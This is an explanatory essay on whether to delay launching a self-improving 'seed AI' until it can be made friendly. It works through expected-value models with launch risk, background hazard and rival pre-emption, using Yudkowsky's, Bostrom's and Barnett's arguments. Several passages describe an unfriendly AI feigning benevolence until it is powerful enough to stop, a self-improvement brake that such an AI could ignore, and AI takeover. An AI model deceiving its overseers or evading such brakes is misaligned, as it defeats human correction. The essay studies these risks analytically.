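# Whether to delay a self-improving AI until it can be made friendly: the expected-value argument

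## The decision to launch or wait

A seed AI is a program able to redesign itself, so that each version builds a more capable one. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement, in which the improved version makes the next round of improvements. According to *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's work, the program starts with very little intelligence and reaches or passes the human level by rewriting its own source code over many rounds. As of 2026, no program does this unaided. AI companies use their own systems for a good deal of coding and research, but people still do part of the work.

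The rapid rise in machine intelligence that might follow has been called an "intelligence explosion" since 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity can design better machines than people can, and those machines can do the same again. He wanted this soon, and his paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." But in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he had written that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

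Whether an intelligence explosion would occur depends on how much further intelligence each gain in intelligence produces. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares this to the multiplication factor in nuclear engineering, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron sets free. If the equivalent number for intelligence is below one, self-improvement dies out. If it is barely above one, AI speeds up the economy over years, and people have some chance to react. If it is well above one, the first system to cross the threshold pulls far ahead of everyone else before anyone can correct it, and its preferences may largely determine the future. Yudkowsky thinks the last case is likely, though many people disagree. In that case, whether to launch or wait is a single, irreversible choice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concedes that there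 may be no single moment of launch, only a spread of smaller advances and deployments, but he keeps the single date because it makes the trade-off easier to see. Most of the other calculations also use a single date.

A friendly AI, in the sense these writers use, is a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add a condition that matters a great deal for a seed AI: the benevolent motivations must stay stable while the system rewrites itself, perhaps through a million code changes in a row. An unfriendly AI is one whose goals are not good for humanity. It need not hate anyone. Human survival takes energy and matter, and a very capable system with some unrelated goal would have other uses for both. Such a system might also imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough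 to stop, so a run of good behaviour before launch is weaker evidence than it looks. ("Aligned" and "misaligned" are the later words for the same two outcomes.)

### Turning the choice into a sum

The calculations all use expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For example, a traveller can reach the airport by bus at no extra cost, or by taxi for £30. The bus has a one-in-ten chance of arriving too late, and rebooking the flight would cost £400. The expected cost of the bus is therefore a tenth of £400, or £40, so the taxi is the better choice, even though the bus would arrive in time nine times out of ten.

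The simplest expected-value calculation for a seed AI gives a friendly outcome the value 1 and every other outcome the value 0, so the expected value of a plan is its probability of ending in a friendly superintelligence. This ignores that some good futures are surely better than others and that the years before launch have value of their own. Binder (2021) makes the same simplification in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, arguing that success would be worth so much that these differences hardly matter.

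The risk at launch is the probability that the AI proves catastrophic if its builders start it at a given date. Launching now succeeds with probability one minus today's risk. Waiting lets the builders reduce that risk. At the extreme, they would wait for a proof of friendliness, a mathematical proof that the system and every successor it creates meet a formal statement of acceptable goals or behaviour. Even if the proof were valid, the formal statement might omit something people care about, or the real machine might violate one of the proof's assumptions.

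But waiting pays off only if nothing else happens in the meantime. Another catastrophe could destroy what was at stake; its yearly probability is the background hazard. Or a less careful project could launch first, which is pre-emption. Write $r(t)$ for the risk at launch after $t$ years of delay, $h$ for the background hazard, $p$ for the yearly chance of pre-emption, and $f$ for the probability that the rival's AI turns out friendly anyway. The chance of success from a plan to wait $t$ years is

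$$P(t) = e^{-(h+p)t}\,(1 - r(t)) \;+\; f\,\frac{p}{h+p}\,\left(1 - e^{-(h+p)t}\right)$$

The factor $e^{-(h+p)t}$ is the probability that neither a catastrophe nor a rival's launch has occurred within $t$ years, when the two together occur at a constant rate of $h+p$ a year. Multiplying it by $1 - r(t)$ gives the probability that the careful project launches and its launch goes well. The rest of the formula covers the cases in which the rival launches first: $1 - e^{-(h+p)t}$ is the probability that one of the two events has occurred by then, $p/(h+p)$ is the share of those cases in which it was the rival's launch, and $f$ is the probability that the outcome is then good by luck. At $t = 0$ the formula reduces to $1 - r(0)$, the value of launching now. With $p = 0$ it has the same structure as Binder's model, the probability of surviving the wait multiplied by the probability of a good launch.

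### The running example

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the risk at launch is 50% today and falls by a tenth with each year of delay, to 45% after one year, 40.5% after two, and so on. Suppose also that each year brings a 0.2% chance of another extinction-level catastrophe and a 3% chance that a rival launches, and that the rival's AI has a 5% chance of being friendly.

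| Years waited | Risk at launch | Chance that nothing has struck first | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 88% | 60% |
| 8 | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| 12 | 14% | 68% | 60% |
| 20 | 6% | 53% | 52% |
| 30 | 2% | 38% | 40% |

At eight years, for instance, the careful project has a 77.4% chance of still being able to decide whether to launch, and a 78.5% chance of a good launch if so. Multiplying these gives 60.8%, and the small chance that a rival launches a friendly AI adds one percentage point.

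The chance of success rises and then falls because each year of delay reduces the risk of a failed launch by less than the year before, while the expected loss from waiting grows. The first year lowers the risk by five percentage points. It also carries a 3.2% chance of losing the opportunity to launch, but a launch would succeed only about half the time, so the expected loss is about 1.6 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After eight years, another year lowers the risk by only about two points. The 3.2% chance now applies to a launch that would succeed nearly four times in five, so the expected loss is about 2.4 points after allowing for the chance that a rival's AI is friendly. By year twenty, another year lowers the risk by 0.6 points, and the expected loss is nearly 3.

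The peak comes at about 7.7 years. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

$$r^{*} = \frac{h + p(1-f)}{s + h + p}$$

Here $s$ is the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which a year of further work lowers the risk at launch, expressed as a continuous rate (10% a year corresponds to $s \approx 0.105$). In the example $r^{*}$ is about 22%. Accepting so high a risk with all of humanity at stake is right only because, on these assumptions, waiting longer would mostly mean that somebody else launches something worse.

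Of the 47% chance that something strikes within twenty years, about 44 points come from the rival and 3 from other catastrophes. Without the rival, and with everything else unchanged, the best wait lengthens to 31 years, by which time the risk at launch is below 2% and the chance of success is 92%. If the rival's AI had an even chance of being friendly instead of one in twenty, being overtaken would do far less harm, and the careful project should wait about 13 years. The one-in-twenty figure reflects a common argument, which McAleese (2022) states briefly in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, that building a friendly AI requires solving two problems, while building an unfriendly one requires solving only one.

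The constant yearly rates are also a simplification. Computing power gets cheaper, so more groups could afford to try over time, and $p$ might well rise, which would shorten the best wait. But a rival that launches fifteen years from now could use fifteen years of published safety research, which would raise $f$ and lengthen the best wait.

### Where the calculations part ways

People who have done this calculation disagree far more about its inputs than about its form, most obviously about the risk of launching today. In 2022, McAleese reasoned that a superintelligence built without any safety work might have a 90% or greater chance of causing catastrophe. Since some safety work had already been done, he concluded that the risk of launching immediately should be between 10% and 90%. He settled on 50% and called the figure very uncertain. He also lists lower estimates: an average of 18% in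 one survey of experts, a median of 5% in another, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for the whole century. But Ord's figure already accounts for the safety work people will probably do before superintelligence arrives, so it does not measure the risk of launching today.

In the running example, the project should launch once the risk falls to 22%, whatever the risk is today. Today's risk only determines how long that takes. A project that starts at 90% risk should wait about 13 years, and even then has only a 52% chance of success. One that starts at 10% should launch at once.

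The speed of safety progress may matter more. McAleese guessed that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so that alignment would take around fifty years to solve if the risk started at 50%. In the running example, the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year and takes 59 years to reach one in a thousand. The timescales are similar, but the two assumptions lead to opposite advice. The risk falls by five points in the first year in the running example, but by only one at McAleese's rate, which is less than the roughly 1.5 points lost by waiting that year when a rival may launch. At McAleese's rate, it is therefore best to launch today if there is a rival like the example's, and to wait the full fifty years if there is none. McAleese was unsure that progress would be linear. If researchers solve the easy problems first, progress will be fast early on and then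 slow, which is closer to the running example, though growth in the number of researchers would counteract the slowdown.

Waiting also carries risk. McAleese compares his one point a year with Ord's estimates of the other dangers. Ord puts the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. All such existing dangers together add only about 0.003% a year. McAleese notes that if these were the only dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. Most of the risk comes from future technologies, especially those that could be used to engineer pandemics. Ord's figures for future technologies add up to about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that gives a background risk of a little under 0.1% a year, so the example's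 0.2% is about double what Ord's numbers imply.

The risk of another catastrophe during a delay would build up unevenly. McAleese uses a distinction from Bostrom's earlier work between state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable, and step risks, which come all at once when a dangerous technology arrives. A delay that extends past such an arrival adds much more risk than the yearly average suggests, while one that ends before it adds less. McAleese's rule is to speed up only if a year without superintelligence adds more than about 1% of existential risk. That threshold is a little too low. At a launch risk of 50%, another catastrophe before launch would destroy only a 50% chance of a good outcome, so the added risk would have to reach about 2% a year to cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety.

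Only some of the calculations include pre-emption, the risk that a competitor launches first. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention in passing that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win an arms race. Binder's formula has no separate term for pre-emption. The running example includes one throughout, because without it the best wait rises from about eight years to about thirty.

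The remaining disagreement is a moral one about whose losses count. On the impersonal view, all future people matter, including those who may never exist, so the aim is to protect humanity's whole future and the background hazard covers only events that would end it. If only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway matter, as on the person-affecting view, their ordinary deaths from age and disease also count as losses from waiting. Bostrom puts average remaining life at forty years, which makes the hazard about 2.5% a year, more than ten times the figure in the running example.

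## Yudkowsky's argument for haste in 2000, and his reversal

In 2000, Yudkowsky believed the background hazard was far higher than the running example's 0.2% a year, even though he counted only events that would end humanity. He feared the kind of nanotechnology that the engineer Eric Drexler had made famous, in which molecule-sized machines build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Such machines might multiply out of control by accident, a scenario known as "grey goo". But in *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document revised in 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) thought deliberate warfare with them was far more likely and far more deadly. By the "Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He wanted a seed AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it could prevent such a war.

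### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky argued that the Cold War never became a nuclear war because nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that nanoweapons lack. He expected powerful organisations to develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could and immediately use it for blackmail or attack. He admitted that he could not describe in detail how the disaster would unfold or predict how individuals and governments would react. But he saw a significant probability that nobody would survive, and he forecast that nanoweapons would destroy the world if no one intervened.

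Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others arrived first. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with an even chance by 2012, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after news of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading (running a human mind on a computer) at 2040. Unless someone sped it up, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology, which was too late, but he thought AI was much easier to speed up than uploading. He also thought a superintelligence with a small laboratory could develop nanotechnology itself, which he guessed would take no more than a couple of days, and spread tiny machines around the world to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

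He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. He suggested that people could design survival stations in space in advance, or a crude seed AI that would run as soon as nanotechnology made computers powerful enough. He reasoned that if any intelligent life survived, someone would eventually build an AI, so only extinction counted as permanent failure. He mentioned that a superintelligence would stop the 150,000 deaths that occur every day, but he ranked the survival of individuals below the survival of the species.

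The appendix says to choose the action with the highest expected value. In its example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, while another has a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of a Singularity. If a Singularity is worth 1 and war is worth 0, the first action looks better. But it leaves only a 20% chance that neither has happened, while the second leaves 35%. If that unresolved state is worth more than a third of a Singularity, the second action is better. Yudkowsky thought such a state could not last, because people would eventually either destroy themselves or invent better minds, and either would end life as we know it. The value of the unresolved state is therefore the chance of a good outcome later, and the case for delay depends on that chance.

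Yudkowsky never did this sum with real estimates, since he thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within an order of magnitude. His dates do imply a rough figure for the hazard $h$, though. An even chance of nanotechnology within ten years corresponds to a constant rate of about 7% a year. If its arrival meant extinction, as in his forecast, $h$ was about 7%, some thirty-five times the running example's figure. With no rivals, and with safety work still lowering the risk at launch by a tenth each year, the level of risk at which to stop waiting is

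$$r^{*} = \frac{h}{s+h} = \frac{0.069}{0.105+0.069} \approx 40\%$$

Even this hazard would not justify launching an AI at once if the AI were more likely than not to be catastrophic. At the running example's 50% risk of catastrophe, the best wait is still about two years. The argument for haste also required a low risk at launch, which Yudkowsky assumed. He wrote that he didn't think people could "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got.

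### An AI that would find its own goals

Yudkowsky was optimistic early on because he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right. In a mailing-list exchange, he expected minds after the Singularity to follow whatever moral reasoning was objectively correct (Yudkowsky, 1998). The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted this, because some very intelligent people are also very wicked and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. Bostrom (1998) agreed that a superintelligence could figure out what people mean by "good" and "right", but he still wanted its builders to give it particular values, since an AI might understand morality without caring about it.

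Yudkowsky preferred to leave the AI's values open. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) contrasted Bostrom's imaginary AI, which starts with the fixed goal of maximising joy, with his own, which starts with an "interim goal system". A month later, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that such an AI could begin without any goals. To choose, it would need to assume only that one option in each choice was "most correct". He added that he had separated this design from objective morality. That made the design less dependent on a contested philosophical claim, but it also removed the reason to expect a good result, because if there is no objective morality for the AI to discover, it might settle on anything.

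Yudkowsky also argued in those years that a superintelligence would discover whatever has true value and act accordingly, and that if nothing has true value, nothing is lost even if it kills everyone. This leaves out the possibility that human lives matter to humans and that a superintelligence knows this without being moved by it. The disagreement also affects what counts as a disaster. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as becoming or creating its successors. Someone who believes that may not regard every replacement of humanity as a failure, although in his strategy document he counted billions of deaths as probably at least a partial failure.

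As a precaution, Yudkowsky wanted the later versions of the software to have a safe and fairly complete goal system, in case one of them took off earlier than expected. But his account of the launch is mostly about hardware and secrecy. Once the AI looked able to reach superintelligence, the team would quietly rent the best available supercomputer and run the AI on it. Within days the AI might control the same machines he feared in the hands of armies, and they would protect people only if he was right about its goals.

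### Designing friendliness without slowing down

By 2001, Yudkowsky no longer relied on the AI to discover morality unaided. *Creating Friendly AI* treated a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction and proposed a design for an AI's goals. He still thought the problem was manageable, partly because a well-designed AI would correct its makers' mistakes. If a programmer's unconscious prejudice distorted one of its beliefs, the AI would test the belief and reject it as it matured. If the prejudice was in the source code, the AI could find it and remove it. This argument works for mistaken beliefs if the AI seeks the truth, but it is much less reassuring about mistakes in the AI's goals, because those would also affect which parts of itself it chose to repair.

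He also predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly. If the rest took ten years, friendliness would add at most about one more. At the running example's 3% yearly chance of pre-emption, that extra year would add roughly a 3% chance of being overtaken, which is small compared with the reduction in risk from making the AI friendly. Differences in funding and talent between projects would matter more than the delay.

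Yudkowsky advised creating a friendly AI shortly after computers became powerful enough for any AI. More computing power reduces the intelligence that researchers need to build an AI, but it does not make friendliness easier. In 2001, he thought building an AI was the harder problem, so anyone clever enough to do it could hopefully make it friendly as well. With much faster computers, any good hacker might build an AI without understanding friendliness, and eventually someone might create one by accident. If brute-force methods became good enough, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. In the general formula, $p$, the chance of pre-emption, therefore rises during a delay, while $f$, the chance that a rival's AI is friendly, falls.

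Yudkowsky had already written in 1998 that somebody would eventually build such an AI, so the safety question was who would build it and when. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he applied this to proposals that humanity give up the technology. If the United States and most other countries stopped, computing would keep getting cheaper, and the ability to build an AI would spread to countries that had not agreed to stop, then to smaller groups, and finally to a lone hacker. He also thought that people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable make bad choices. They might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, which is an 85.5% chance of extinction overall, to a plan with a 20% chance of extinction.

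The race against nanotechnology remained part of Yudkowsky's argument. He wanted to confront AI first because he thought a friendly AI would help more with the dangers of nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would help with the dangers of AI.

Competition also limited Yudkowsky's safeguards. One of them, "controlled ascent", was a brake on self-improvement. The AI would count the improvements it had made to itself since its programmers last checked on it. After, say, 50,000, it would regard further growth as slightly undesirable and call the programmers. After 51,000, it would stop and wait for them. He wanted this process to be fast enough that a less careful project would not gain a significant lead. He also acknowledged that an AI that really understood why it should slow down would probably be friendly enough to handle a rapid ascent anyway. The brake depends on the AI's cooperation,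 so it offers little protection against an AI whose goals are already wrong.

### The change of mind in late 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his reversal to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and asked what they would have done. He concluded that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He credits this conclusion to a new understanding of optimisation, the process of searching many possibilities for those that best meet some goal. Only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI might end up with are good for people, so a builder who does not know how to give it one of those goals should expect to fail. Yudkowsky had previously assumed that the outcome would be good unless something went wrong, but he now thought disaster was the default.

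His account also helps explain why *Creating Friendly AI* warned about extinction but advised haste. He had long accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but he believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong. When he later accepted that friendliness needed work, he still did not really believe that he could fail. In 2002 he decided that he had to stop and say that he was not ready to write the code. He wrote that the only rule that could have saved him when he was ignorant was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. The Singularity Institute, which he had helped found in 2000, later turned this rule into a demand for proof.

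The obvious objection to delay is that careless projects will overtake a careful one, and Yudkowsky had used it himself. Much of his answer is that researchers take a rival's victory more seriously because they can imagine it more easily than their own mistake killing everybody. That may explain why the objection is popular, but it does not refute it. His more substantial point is that a project can be safer than all its competitors and still be fatal.

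Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pressed the objection in the comments. He expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that worked on friendliness first would probably not be the first to launch. Another commenter replied that speed is pointless unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome.

The general formula supports both positions, at different times. The expected loss from a rival in a year of waiting is $p(1-r-f)$, which is the chance that the rival launches multiplied by how much likelier the careful project's AI is to be friendly. If the careful project has a 95% risk of disaster today and the rival's AI has a 5% chance of being friendly, the two are equally dangerous, so nothing is lost if the rival launches first. The expected loss grows as the careful project reduces its risk. With the running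 example's other numbers, a project that starts at 95% should wait about 14 years, which raises its chance of success from 5% to 52%. Waiting until the risk was one in a thousand would take about 65 years, and the chance of success would be about 17%. Yudkowsky's answer is therefore a good reason not to launch now, but a weaker reason to wait for near-certainty.

In the same discussion, he told Legg that friendliness was a constraint on an AI's entire design, not a module to add to it, and that it ruled out a large share of possible designs. This differs sharply from his estimate that friendliness would take a tenth of the programming effort. It also makes Legg's worry more serious, since a careful project would fall further behind.

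### One formula, opposite advice

Changing the risk at launch is enough to reverse the advice, even if the danger from nanotechnology stays as high as Yudkowsky once thought. In the table, that danger stays at about 7% a year, rivals are left out, and safety work reduces the risk at launch by a tenth each year. The columns show the chance of success and differ only in today's risk at launch. The 5% and 95% are illustrative, since Yudkowsky gave no figures.

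| Years waited | If today's risk is 5% | If today's risk is 50% | If today's risk is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% | 20% |
| 4 | 73% | 51% | 29% |
| 8 | 56% | 45% | 34% |
| 15 | 35% | 32% | 28% |

If the launch has a 5% chance of failing, a year's delay makes it only half a percentage point safer, while the risk of nanotechnological war lowers the chance of success by more than six points, so the project should launch immediately. If the chance of failure is 95%, the first year of delay makes the launch 9.5 points safer, and the risk of war lowers the chance of success by only about a third of a point, because that chance is already so small. The best wait is then about eight years.

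Yudkowsky had estimated the risk at launch using his own judgement, and he came to think that his ignorance had biased the estimate in a way that more careful arithmetic would not have fixed. Someone who does not know how an AI could go wrong cannot estimate how often it will, and may easily assume there is no problem because they do not see one.

The forecast about nanotechnology failed too. Yudkowsky had allowed at most a 5% chance that nanotechnology would arrive outside the period from 2002 to 2020, but as of 2026 nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler that can copy itself. His date of 2020 for AI also passed without a seed AI, though AI is now clearly closer than nanotechnology. With hindsight, his assumptions about the hazard were a separate reason to doubt the case for haste. If other catastrophes threatened only 0.2% a year and there were no rivals, even a project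 with a 5% risk at launch should have waited about nine years. Waiting would have raised its chance of success from 95% to 96%, and whether that one percentage point justifies the delay depends on how much is at stake.

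## Bostrom's 2003 argument for safety over speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. He was addressing utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is. The argument also became the standard reason for putting safety before speed in AI, where delay and risk trade off in the same way.

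### The price of a second

Bostrom begins by arguing that the energy stars now radiate into empty space could support people. He limits himself to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, with about ten trillion stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ at a time. At roughly a century per life, every second of delay loses about a hundred trillion ($10^{14}$) lives. He estimates that if computers could run human minds, each star could support about $10^{25}$ of them, and the loss would rise to $10^{29}$ lives a second.

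Bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, and a friendly superintelligence might bring it forward by centuries, so the case for haste looks overwhelming.

But humanity might also never settle space, and that would cost every one of those lives for as long as the stars could have supported them. Suppose the resources last $T$ years and every settled year has the same value. If humanity starts $t$ years late and has a probability $P$ of getting there at all, the expected number of settled years is $P(T-t)$. An extra year of delay costs $P$ years. An extra percentage point of probability gains $0.01(T-t)$. For a delay that is short compared with $T$, one point is therefore worth

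$$\frac{0.01\,T}{P}$$

years. With a billion years of resources and success almost certain, that is ten million years. If success is only an even bet, it is twenty million, because each year of delay then costs only half a year in expectation. The number of lives per second has cancelled out. It makes no difference to the comparison whether a second is worth $10^{14}$ lives or $10^{29}$, since delay and extinction lose the same kind of year, and only the length of the future matters.

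Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could replace their usual rule with "Minimize existential risk!" An existential risk is one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth early, or to destroy most of its potential for good. Toby Ord's *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* gives the general reason, which is that the value of avoiding extinction grows with the length of humanity's future, while the value of reaching some stage of progress sooner usually does not.

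### A billion years in the running example

Suppose a friendly launch would open up a billion years of settled space, a failed one would be worth nothing, and neither a rival nor another catastrophe can interrupt the wait. The years before launch also count for nothing. With the running example's 50% risk, the expected number of good years is

$$V(t) = (T-t)\,(1-r(t)), \qquad r(t) = 0.5\,e^{-st}$$

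where $s \approx 0.105$ is the rate of safety progress. The best launch date comes when one more year gains exactly as much as it loses:

$$(T-t)\,s\,r(t) = 1-r(t)$$

The left side is the gain: a year's work removes $s\,r(t)$ of risk, and what it saves is the whole remaining future. The right side is the loss of one settled year, multiplied by the chance that it would have been a good one. By then $r$ is tiny, and $t$ is negligible beside a billion, so the risk at which to launch is about $1/(sT)$, or one in a hundred million. Getting down to that level takes

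$$t^{*} \approx \frac{\ln(0.5\,sT)}{s} \approx \frac{17.8}{0.105} \approx 169 \text{ years}$$

The wait is only 169 years, even though each percentage point of risk is worth ten million years, because the remaining risk shrinks to one percentage point by year 37. After 169 years, another year of waiting lowers the risk by about one in a billion, which is worth one year of a billion-year future. Making the future ten times longer therefore adds only about 22 years to the wait.

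| Length of the future | What one point is worth if success is nearly certain | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year | 15 years |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 37 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 103 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 169 years |

The top row may be the most useful. On these assumptions, even someone who cares only about the next century should wait fifteen years, so the case for some delay does not depend on astronomical stakes.

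If the future would last a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of it, which is equivalent to a background hazard of one in a billion a year. The running example's usual hazard, 0.2% a year, is two million times larger, and with it the best wait is 31 years. On the impersonal view, then, the lost time matters very little, and the main loss from delay comes from the risk of losing everything in the meantime. McAleese assumes this when he compares the two risks directly and counts no loss for the year itself.

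### Who counts, and for how long

Bostrom takes the impersonal view in his calculation. If failing to create someone harms nobody, as many people think, both sides of his comparison become much smaller, because nearly all the lives forgone through delay or extinction are those of possible people. Only the effects on people alive now would remain.

Other views count possible people without simply adding up their welfare. If average welfare is what matters, for instance, a bigger population is not better in itself, and the argument in *Astronomical Waste* seems to lose its force. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) finds that the argument can regain its force if the universe already contains a very large background population. The value of avoiding extinction on such views can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of future people, as long as their lives would be noticeably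 better than those in the background. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues that reducing existential risk should not be the only priority, makes a similar point about views on which total value has an upper limit. If the background is large enough, anything humanity does changes total welfare by a relatively small amount, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to the welfare added.

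The assumption that a good launch buys a billion years is harder to defend.

 

The philosopher David Thorstad tests that assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He gives every century the same value and the same chance $r$ of extinction, so the expected future is $(1-r)/r$ centuries. That is four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth $0.01/r$ centuries, or five years when $r$ is 20%. Even if value rises with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth less than five centuries like the present one.

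For the expected future to be a billion years, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. Anyone who thinks today's risk is high and still expects such a future must believe that the risk will fall enormously once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and argues that the evidence for it is weak. A seed AI could end that period, since Yudkowsky expected a friendly superintelligence to deal with most other dangers. But then Bostrom's estimate of how much delay a reduction in risk is worth depends on the superintelligence doing so. If the running example's 0.2% yearly hazard continued forever after launch, the expected future would be about 500 years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth about five years of delay.

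Exponential growth weakens the case for waiting. If value grew by 2% a year until the end, each year of delay would remove about 2% of the total, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth six months of delay, and the best wait in the running example would be about 11 years. *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* recognises that speed can compete with safety in this case, but considers such growth unlikely over the very long run.

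Bostrom's calculation also depends on the future ending on a fixed date, so that starting later leaves less time. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the end date might move instead. If civilisation ends when the sun burns out, a year's delay removes a year from the end, when life may be at its best. If civilisation ends because it exhausts its resources or invents a fatal weapon, delaying all progress by a year also postpones the end by a year, and nothing is lost. This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to delaying AI alone, because other technology would keep advancing.

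### If misaligned AIs have good lives

The calculation assigns a failed launch a value of zero. That is reasonable for an asteroid that kills everyone, because nothing comes afterwards, but a misaligned superintelligence might go on to fill the galaxies with minds it creates. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) objects that people who apply Bostrom's argument to AI confuse the end of civilisation with the replacement of humans. A strict utilitarian gives equal weight to equal well-being, whatever kind of creature has it. Barnett therefore argues that the usual case for delay depends on a special attachment to the human species, which he rejects as a form of discrimination.

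Barnett gives several reasons to think misaligned AIs could have lives of value. Consciousness may have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive worm, so it may be common in complex minds. AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up human concepts of what matters, even if their preferences differ from ours. Humans are also not very utilitarian. They spend most of their money on their own families and might protect wilderness that a utilitarian would cover with computers running happy minds. Barnett concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral for a utilitarian, though he supports it for the sake of people alive today.

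The objection works only if an unfriendly future would be at least very nearly as valuable as a friendly one. If an unfriendly outcome is worth a fraction $u$ of a friendly one, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $(1-u)$ times as much as before. If misaligned AIs achieved 90% of the value, that reduction would still be worth a million years of delay, and the best wait would shorten only from 169 years to 147. Launching at once is best only if $u$ is above 1 or within about one part in fifty million of it. Barnett can reply that nobody knows which future would be better, and that if the uncertainty is symmetrical, the expected difference is zero. Safety work would then have no value on this view, however long the future is. This reply depends on there being no reason to expect one future to be better than the other.

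A commenter named Rohin uses a toy model to argue that a utilitarian should prefer an aligned AI. Suppose there are a million possible values. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, and an aligned AI gives each a thousandth of the resources. A misaligned AI draws its values at random from the million. If it draws $S$ of them, utilitarianism has an $S$-in-a-million chance of being included and would then get a $1/S$ share, so its expected share is one in a million. Barnett answers that the same reasoning should make people fear the next generation, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a tradition 500 years ago. Rohin worries about that a little, but he expects to have much more in common with future humans than with misaligned AIs. The model's weak point is the random draw, since Barnett claims that training on human data makes an AI's values far from random. Still,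 Rohin's conclusion holds if humans are even somewhat more likely than the AIs to pursue what a utilitarian values.

Another commenter, Ryan, argues that most of the value would come from people deliberately using resources to create good lives, which could produce far more well-being than ordinary economic activity does by accident. On that view, the outcome depends on how many of those in charge want to do this and think carefully about it, and he expects humans to do better than AIs. Another argument is that human control keeps options open. If it turned out to be good for AIs with unfamiliar values to spread through space, humans who were still in control could let them, whereas an AI takeover would be hard to undo. Barnett points out that this assumes humans would choose well, but the option has some value even if they would do so only some of the time.

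### Futures worse than extinction

An unfriendly outcome could have negative value, for example if the AI created vast numbers of suffering minds. If it were as bad as a friendly outcome is good, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of twenty million years, and the best wait would rise from 169 years to about 175. If it were a thousand times as bad, the best wait would still be only about 234 years. The bigger change is that extinction during the wait would be less bad than a failed launch. With a 0.2% background hazard, the best wait rises from 31 years to 38 if an unfriendly outcome is as bad as a friendly one is good. The builders may also have reason never to launch, because if failure is a thousand times as bad as success is good, launching is worse than an empty universe until the risk of failure is below about one in a thousand.

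*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. Making this society ten times larger seems to make it many times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it nearly ten times better. If goodness has an upper limit and badness has none, the worst futures can outweigh the best by an enormous factor. The paper estimates that about $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach, so on such a view human survival would be bad in expectation if the probability that someone devotes all of them to producing misery were more than one in $10^{22}$. The paper presents this as a difficulty for theories with an upper limit on value, and it does not recommend extinction.

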